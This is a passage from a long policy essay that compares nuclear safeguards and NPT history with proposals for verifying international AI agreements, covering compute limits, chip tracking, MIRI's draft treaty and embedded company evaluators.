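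If a government cannot explain a discrepancy, the case goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it refers the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its assistance from the state, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that every country must enforce.

### What a missing kilogram means

The books never balance exactly, because no instrument is perfect and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

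MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

If nobody has taken anything and the measurements are unbiased, MUF should average zero. How far it strays from zero depends on the measurement error, which grows with the amount of material a plant handles. Here are two imaginary reprocessing plants, both with a standard error of 1 percent of the plutonium received, which is about what the IAEA expects from a well-run plant:

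| Plutonium, in kilograms | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 | 200 |
| Received during the year | 100 | 8,000 |
| Shipped during the year | 95 | 7,900 |
| Closing stock | 24 | 270 |
| **MUF** | **1** | **30** |
| Standard error | 1 | 80 |
| MUF that triggers an alarm | 1.6 | 132 |
| Loss with a 95% chance of triggering it | 3.3 | 263 |

The alarm goes off when the measured loss exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens in 5 percent of years when nothing is missing. A theft must be twice that large to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. At the small plant, that is less than half a significant quantity, so the accounts reliably detect the theft of a full one. At the large plant, it is about 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kilograms there would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

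Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. In 2003 Japanese officials announced that an older and much smaller plant, at Tokai, had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, or more than 25 significant quantities. They attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and errors in the original estimates. Nobody showed that any plutonium had gone to a weapon, but the accounts alone were not enough to rule it out.

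Taking stock every month would help, because the plant would handle about 667 kilograms between checks and inspectors could reliably notice a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms. But an operator who removed two-thirds of a kilogram a month would have a significant quantity within a year while barely changing any single month's figures. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and instruments that run continuously.

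### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Even perfect accounts cover only the material that a government declares. Iraq, which joined the NPT in 1969, let the IAEA inspect its declared material, mostly at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and the accounts for that material balanced.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors who could go anywhere. They discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of which had been at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the regular inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that the United States had declassified because it seemed obsolete. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

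Iraq had also planned to misuse material that the inspectors did know about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors and build one bomb. Inspectors would eventually have noticed that the fuel was missing, but they came only about twice a year, and Iraq hoped to finish the bomb before the IAEA could react. Air raids the following January stopped the work.

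Iraq is better seen as a fault in the design of safeguards than as an exception to their success, which is how Afina and Lewis treat it, because the inspectors did roughly what member states had asked them to do. The agency could request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it had never done so, and it had no satellite pictures or intelligence of its own to help it decide where to look.

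### What the samples revealed in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from damaged fuel. This time inspectors took samples of dust and waste and analysed them in detail.

The analysis relies on the decay of plutonium-241, which makes up some of the plutonium in spent fuel. Half of it decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows when somebody last purified the plutonium. The samples gave several dates rather than one, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it. North Korea had apparently separated more plutonium than it admitted, though the samples could not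 show how much more.

American satellite pictures showed two sites in North Korea that looked like hidden nuclear waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

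A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme under the watch of inspectors, until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested its first bomb in 2006. The IAEA has had no access since 2009 and now monitors the country mainly by satellite, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. In November 2026, its Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had extended an enrichment plant.

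The inspectors were much more successful in North Korea than in Iraq. They caught a false declaration within months, thirteen years before the country's first nuclear test. Other governments then had to decide how to respond, and they could not make North Korea open the two sites.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members responded to both cases with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards. A state that adopts it has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to visit other places and take environmental samples to check for undeclared nuclear work.

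The Additional Protocol changes what inspectors can conclude. According to figures from Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries with the protocol remained in peaceful use. In another 60 countries with the protocol, the agency was still looking for undeclared activity and could confirm only that their declared material remained in peaceful use. It could conclude no more than that about the 45 countries with comprehensive safeguards but no protocol, and Iraq had once had a clean record under similar safeguards.

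No state has to accept the Additional Protocol, and some have used it to bargain. Iran agreed to apply it under the 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers but stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

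The inspectors have also lost track of material they had already measured. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) puts Iran's stock before the attacks at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, consistent with Grossi's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran has not told the agency what happened to the uranium.

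Late that June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament had passed, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). By November 2025 inspectors were back at many undamaged sites, but another war began on 28 February 2026. *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) said the agency had been unable to conduct any inspections in Iran during the period covered by Grossi's September report. In the following quarter it inspected only the Bushehr power station, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

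Iran blames the attacks on its nuclear sites for inspectors' lack of access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador Najafi (2026) argued that nobody can give inspectors safe access to sites under threat of bombing, and that the IAEA itself had first withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He cited international treaty law, which allows a state to suspend an obligation that events have made impossible to perform. He also said that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material. The European Union replied that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances and that inspectors had no technical reason to stay away.

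Iran's safety argument was much stronger while bombs were falling on its nuclear sites than it is as a reason to refuse every visit for a year and a half. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told an interviewer in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests it is also withholding access to get something in return. The point about the missing gram proves little now, because inspectors can't tell whether anyone has diverted the uranium if they can't find it.

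On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The Council passed a series of sanctions after the 2006 referral. Russia and China voted against the new one and can veto any sanctions, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action unlikely.

In November, Iran argued that the United States sits on the Board and would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee it would not use the information to choose targets. Soviet negotiators had made similar complaints about spies during the test-ban talks, but Iran could point to attacks that had already happened.

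### The US–Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia wants a civilian nuclear industry, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said the country will build nuclear weapons if Iran does. On 22 July 2026, Saudi Arabia signed a cooperation agreement and a separate safeguards agreement with the United States (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The cooperation agreement would let the Saudis enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave up both in a similar agreement in 2009 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

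Saudi Arabia has accepted comprehensive safeguards but not the Additional Protocol. The safeguards text sent to the IAEA's Board allows inspections at 24 hours' notice, or two hours when inspectors are already on a site. The protocol sets the same notice periods, but these visits are limited to sites that Saudi Arabia has declared. Saudi Arabia promises to keep enrichment and reprocessing at those sites, but inspectors would have no right to check anywhere else at short notice, which leaves open the gap that Iraq exploited.

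Grossi nevertheless called the arrangement a "very satisfactory outcome" in November. He had said in September that the extra powers being prepared came close to the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). His praise is weaker evidence because he is also running for UN Secretary-General and needs the United States at least to accept his candidacy. Congress received the agreement on 24 August and has 90 days of continuous session to block it.

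For decades the United States encouraged other countries to adopt the protocol. It has now settled for less because it wants the sale and the alliance, much as commercial interests limited the suppliers' group in the 1970s. Inspection rights depend on what suppliers demand and what the inspected state will accept.

### Whether states would admit AI inspectors

Most countries have accepted international inspection of their nuclear material, and well over a hundred later agreed to more intrusive rules. This is evidence against the claim that sovereign states will never admit AI inspectors. Many countries accepted inspection because they wanted foreign technology, and many because they wanted proof that their neighbours were not building bombs. A country that needs American AI chips today is in roughly the same position as one that needed American reactor fuel in 1965, and suppliers could likewise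 ask it to agree to inspection.

Pressure from suppliers to accept inspections would work less well on the countries that lead in AI. No supplier is likely to demand inspections from the United States, and China is developing its own chips partly to escape such pressure. Both countries would need a motive more like the one behind the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side admitted inspectors because it wanted to see what the other was doing.

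Any state could also stop cooperating with inspectors, as North Korea and Iran did. Even then, inspection is useful, because a refusal warns other governments that something may be wrong. The value of the warning depends on how much time it gives them to respond. Iran would still have to enrich its uranium a little further and then build a weapon. A state that expelled AI inspectors might already have a dangerous model, in which case the warning would come too late.

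Iran's fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets could also arise with AI. A government that took seriously the threats of sabotage behind "mutual assured AI malfunction" would be reluctant to show foreign inspectors which of its data centres did the most advanced work.

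## What an AI agreement could check

The 1963 test ban covered only explosions that governments could detect from outside each other's territory. Governments that wanted to limit an AI agreement in the same way would first have to work out which AI activities outsiders can see:

| Activity | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | A few very large factories and their suppliers | Where some of the chips go afterwards |
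| Running a large data centre | The building, its heat and its power supply | What the chips are computing |
| Training a model on thousands of chips | That a large data centre is busy | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Training on a few chips, or at many scattered sites | Very little | Almost everything |
| Using a finished model | Public products | Private use, such as hacking |
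| Research on algorithms | Published papers | Work by a few people on ordinary computers |

Chip factories and large data centres are the nearest AI equivalent to an atmospheric test, but they are not dangerous in themselves. The 1963 treaty banned the atmospheric explosion itself. Inspectors need some view of what happens inside a data centre to learn whether it is breaking a rule about training.

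### What nuclear inspectors got right and wrong

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) appears to be the first detailed comparison between nuclear verification and the needs of an AI treaty. Baker, working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, examined IAEA safeguards, the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and test-ban monitoring. The strongest system in each field had no known major failure.

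That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few governments have tried to evade those systems. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build secret fuel plants while the Additional Protocol was in force there. Under the older safeguards, inspectors missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The negotiators of those safeguards tended to assume that spy agencies would find any secret plant and that most countries could not master the technology to build one. An AI treaty that let inspectors see only declared data centres would repeat the mistake of leaving secret sites unchecked.

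Baker concluded that checking compliance with rules on large-scale training need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. This would first require engineers to find an affordable way to check what chips had been doing without exposing a company's secrets, and governments to set up a modest system that they could expand later. Nuclear history strongly supports starting small, since the IAEA began with small reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. It offers much less guidance on the engineering, on which Baker's optimistic conclusion depends.

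Under the New START treaty of 2010, the host country opened the front of a missile but put soft covers over the warheads, so inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. An AI treaty needs a similar way for inspectors to check a computation without learning its secrets.

### Six ways to check

Two years later, Baker returned to the problem with four co-authors in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND. They interviewed 18 experts and described six verification methods, all for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

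| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps a signed record of its work | Needs major development |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the company declared | Needs development, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the power used with what the declared work should have needed | Needs development, and leaves a margin of error |
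| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other, as they already do | In use, but other countries find it hard to check the results |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a supplement to the six, because the pictures can help find a large data centre but may miss one that is underground, under water or split between many sites.

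To check a declared training run, inspectors would need the company's code, its data and intermediate results from the training. They would pick a stretch at random, repeat it on computers they trusted, and see whether they got roughly the same result. The company could guard the room where this happened and let out only a short verdict, such as pass or fail, so that nobody left with the model. A dishonest company might still submit results it had never computed, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this. Repeating the work would show only that the declared training took place, but power meters would help to show that the chips had done little else.

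Features built into the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but hackers keep breaking them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them would cost about $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that many chips to data centres in 2023.

Spending on better methods has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work. Monitoring of underground nuclear tests took most of the 1960s to become reliable, even after the US government greatly increased its spending on seismology.

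Whistleblowing and interviews need no new hardware, and they are more likely to reveal a violation because building a leading model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. If 20 people know, it is 18 percent. A government would pick people it trusted, which would lower both figures. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to report violations or be interviewed.

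A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, it will hide a data centre. The main defence is to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspectors checking random samples along the way. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want to track chips, but they accept that some of their proposed controls, especially those that require changes to hardware, are not ready to use. They took most of their proposals from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has since drafted a complete treaty.

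### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement. These are its main terms:

- **Training limits.** Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or give an existing one more than 10^23 operations of further training.
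- **Approval.** Any training above 10^22 operations needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed techniques.
- **Clusters.** Within 120 days, governments must bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Production.** Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they cannot monitor must stop making them.
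- **Research.** Governments ban or supervise work on more powerful general-purpose AI, more efficient training and better AI chips.
- **Enforcement.** A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. As a last resort, members may use sabotage or military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

Developers had already trained models above the proposed training limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The agreement would let people keep using those models. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses that negotiators should revise, and concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

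The limit on cluster size is so low because even fairly small clusters can break the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. The other times in this table follow from that figure, on the generous assumption that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones. The middle column gives their judgement of how easily governments could find each cluster.

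| Number of H100s | Ease of finding them | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Starting to become difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years |

From outside a country, intelligence agencies could probably enforce a limit of 10,000 chips, but they might miss a cluster of 1,000, which could complete a banned training run in under two weeks. To find clusters of that size, Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, police investigations and compulsory reporting, with foreign inspectors watching. These methods work only if the government under suspicion is making an honest effort.

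If sensors measured the work of 100,000 chips in declared data centres to within 1 percent, the error could still equal the work of 1,000 chips. Inspectors have the same problem when they measure plutonium at large reprocessing plants.

When members suspect a secret site, they can ask for a challenge inspection, which must begin within 24 hours of approval. Each country must accept up to 20 a year. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Soviet delegates had wanted a veto of this kind over test-ban inspections. Both countries would still have spies, as well as inspectors at declared sites, but the veto would let each country keep inspectors out of the secret sites they most need to visit.

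### Whether a rival would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI agreements because it intends to break them. They are arguing against AI arms control in general, not MIRI's draft. They say American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. The United States would then slow down, and China, which is behind, would catch up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control.

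Dodge and Hochberg also consider it almost impossible to verify an agreement with a hostile government, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change an inspector could see. According to a note at the end of their article, Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, using ideas from a conversation with one of them. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise.

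Inspectors could not police every use of a model, which is a good reason to leave most uses out of a treaty. The objection that inspectors could not verify compliance is weaker for chips, because export controls, the proposed alternative, also depend on knowing where chips go. But stopping chips at a border is easier than finding them inside China, which has begun to make its own, so a treaty would need much better tracking than export controls do.

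The history of cheating is also more mixed than they suggest. Baker found only one accusation of serious, secret cheating under the three missile treaties that had extensive inspections. It came 26 years after the 1987 treaty took effect, when the United States said Russia had tested a forbidden missile. Governments made several accusations under treaties with weaker checks, such as those relying on satellites alone. Inspections may have deterred cheating, but governments with little wish to cheat may also have been the only ones to accept them.

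A rival's bad faith matters less if others would discover a violation in time to respond. Under the test ban, they would almost certainly have discovered one in time, at least for atmospheric tests. With AI, governments could be that confident only about the largest computing clusters.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory support arms control but think it is not ready for AI. They point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that independent experts could confirm. The 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model will cause harm. Inspectors could measure chips, power and operations, but a treaty based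 on those figures would control how much computing developers use, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous their models are.

### What would move out of sight

After 1963 the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons. A limit on large training runs would give AI developers similar reasons to work harder on efficient algorithms, train existing models further and spread training over many small sites. Developers could also let finished models compute for longer before answering, which can improve results without new training. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to keep driving progress if governments limit only computing power, so they propose restricting research as well. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

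Whether this would defeat an agreement depends on what governments want from it. The 1963 test ban satisfied governments that wanted less fallout, because rock contained the debris from underground tests, but not those that wanted to end the arms race. An AI agreement to prevent superintelligence would have the same weakness, since a superintelligent system would be just as dangerous if someone built it with a clever algorithm on a few hidden chips. The agreement could still delay superintelligence, because developers who could not use large clusters would lose their best-tested way of improving models.

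Nuclear tests became harder to hide after 1963 as seismologists improved their methods, but AI training is likely to become easier to hide because it keeps getting more efficient. Within a few years, a dangerous training run that needs 10,000 chips today could fit on a cluster that governments would struggle to find.

Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could hold back any particular capability indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. A partial agreement could serve this more modest purpose even if some AI development escaped monitoring.

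### Evaluators inside the companies

Only people inside a company can see its research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues suggest placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work would be hard to distinguish from banned research. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station.

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

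In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements show that a leading developer can let outsiders watch its work closely and still protect its secrets well enough to stay in business. They are much weaker evidence that this would work under a treaty, because both companies volunteered and neither had to admit inspectors from a rival state. Under MIRI's draft, Anthropic might have to accept an auditor sent by the Chinese government, and a Chinese developer might have to accept one sent by the US government.

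## How the NPT was agreed and how much restraint it explains

The kind of AI treaty MIRI proposes would require the United States and China to agree on terms while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union twice tried to agree on who could have nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, but they agreed on the NPT in 1968, largely because it demanded much less of them.

### What the Baruch Plan asked of each side

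On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He took most of it from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, including an international authority that would run every dangerous nuclear activity. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no Security Council member should be able to veto that punishment.

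The plan would have taken effect in stages:

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Keeps its bombs and may make more | Opens its territory to a survey of uranium and gives up work on a bomb |
| Middle | Releases its secrets step by step | Hands mines and plants to an authority it expects the West to dominate |
| Once controls are working | Stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Remains without bombs and cannot veto punishment |

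If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known where the Soviet Union's uranium was, while the Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy and still had no bomb. But the Americans had a reason for this order too. If they had disarmed first and the Soviet Union had cheated, they would have lost their advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviets were complying.

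Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Backovsky and Bryson write that the Soviet Union vetoed the plan, but it cast that veto only in June 1948, in the Security Council, when the talks were already deadlocked.

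Scholars disagree about why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a history that Hatz summarises, blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, say the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that an AI proposal which locks in one country's lead won't look fair to its rivals.

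A fairer timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, quotes Gromyko's recollection, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Neither leader seems to have wanted the outcome the plan was meant to produce, so its failure is poor evidence for the lesson about fairness, though the lesson is still sound.

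### From an Irish resolution to a treaty

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning for a much more limited agreement that would leave existing arsenals alone and stop other countries from acquiring their own. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement in which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them or the information needed to make them, and all other states would promise not to make or acquire any. These two promises later became the first two articles of the NPT.

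Negotiators took years to agree on what "control" meant, because of NATO. The United States already kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe, under American guard, for allied forces to use in a war. In the early 1960s it also promoted a Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. American officials hoped this would give West Germany enough of a role that it wouldn't want its own bomb. Soviet officials thought it would give West Germany some control over the use of nuclear weapons, and refused to sign any treaty that allowed it.

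In July 1963 President Kennedy told Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The test made Washington take proliferation more seriously. If a country as poor as China could build a bomb, many others could, and India and Japan now had a nuclear-armed neighbour. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. In January 1965 it urged a much greater effort against proliferation, even at the expense of the NATO fleet.

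Few people in Europe were enthusiastic about the fleet, and Johnson let the plan lapse. In late 1966 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on wording that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient whatsoever. This wording ruled out a jointly owned fleet. It did not mention American weapons that stayed under American guard on allied soil, and the Soviet Union, which knew about them, did not press the issue. The allies got a NATO committee where they could discuss nuclear plans.

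In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts that left the article on safeguards blank. They filled it in the following January, after more argument over demands from industry in West Germany and elsewhere. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

The ambiguity about NATO remains. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that, at the NPT review conference in May 2026, Western European governments had to defend stationing American weapons on their territory as compatible with the treaty.

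Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. It also mattered which countries had to give something up. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to give up its chance of catching up. Under the NPT, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and other countries gave up that chance instead, and neither superpower had to scrap any warheads.

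### The bargain, article by article

| Article | What members agreed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or help others to make them | Weapons on an ally's soil under the owner's guard |
| II | Other states will not receive, make or seek help in making them | Civilian work that brings a country close to a bomb |
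| III | Non-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and exporters demand safeguards on what they sell to such states | Full inspection in the weapon states |
| IV | Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help should do so | Enrichment and reprocessing, which remain legal |
| V | Weapon states will share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply | Nothing of importance, since nobody found a use for them |
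| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Any deadline |
| VII | Groups of states may ban nuclear weapons from their region | Whether the weapon states will respect the ban |
| VIII | Members may hold a review conference every five years, and each weapon state can block an amendment | What happens if a conference fails |
| IX | The treaty starts when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others have ratified it | A way for later nuclear powers to join as weapon states |
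| X | A member may leave on three months' notice, and after 25 years the members decide how long to extend the treaty | Penalties for leaving |

Non-weapon states made the larger sacrifice. Many had wanted a binding promise that nobody would attack them with nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not include one. They got help with civilian technology, a vague promise of disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. That assurance may have been worth the most. Two neighbours might each prefer to have no bomb as long as the other has none. If both join and admit inspectors, neither has to build one in case the other does.

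The treaty was weak at first. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China refused to join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, and some of them had active weapons programmes.

### The nuclear powers that never appeared

People who argue that states controlled nuclear technology often start with President Kennedy's warning in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five weapon states that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, goes further and credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

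Kennedy relied on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. The table sets this and other forecasts, which Robichaud collected, against what happened:

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | US intelligence expects a Soviet bomb by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest | First Soviet test in August 1949 |
| Early 1963 | McNamara's study names eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel | China and Israel did by 1973. India tested in 1974, and South Africa built bombs later |
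| March 1963 | Kennedy warns of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | Six to eight by 1980, depending on whether India and South Africa count |
| 1975 | The CIA lists ten more potential nuclear powers | Since 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired the bomb |

Half of the countries on McNamara's list eventually built a nuclear explosive, and two of them did so on the schedule he predicted. But he was wrong to expect that many more countries would then follow as the cost of a bomb fell by a factor of two to five.

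Kennedy's number was not absurd either. Six countries acquired the bomb in the 25 years before the NPT came into force in 1970, or about one every four years. At that pace, about 13 more would have acquired it over the next 56 years, for a total of 19. Only four more did, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its six weapons.

Proliferation slowed to less than a third of its earlier pace, but the timing alone doesn't show that the treaty was the cause. The countries with the most money and the strongest motives probably acquired weapons first, so the pace might have fallen anyway. Kennedy also wanted support for a test ban, which gave him good reason to emphasise the worst case. NTI's figure is even weaker evidence, because it uses a forecast of what might happen as a record of what would have happened.

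### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Comparing NPT members with countries outside the treaty can make it look more effective than it is, because governments with no interest in a bomb are the most likely to join. Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 want a bomb, and that half of those 20 will try to build one whether or not they join. The other 80 never will. If 78 of the uninterested countries join, along with 4 of the interested ones, then 2 of the 82 members will try, or about 2 percent. Among the 18 outsiders, 8 will try, or 44 percent. The gap in this invented example comes entirely from which countries joined, since the treaty changed no country's behavior.

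In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared NPT members with non-members, adjusting for how willing each country already was to commit to treaties. They estimated this willingness from the country's record of joining other treaties. They concluded that NPT membership makes a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but a government can sign treaties enthusiastically and still want a bomb. Sweden supported disarmament at the UN while its scientists worked on weapons. Only a few dozen countries have ever shown serious interest in nuclear weapons, so a handful of them can change the result. The method could also understate the treaty's effect. If the NPT led exporters to restrict sales to everyone, it also restrained countries that never joined, and comparing members with outsiders would miss this.

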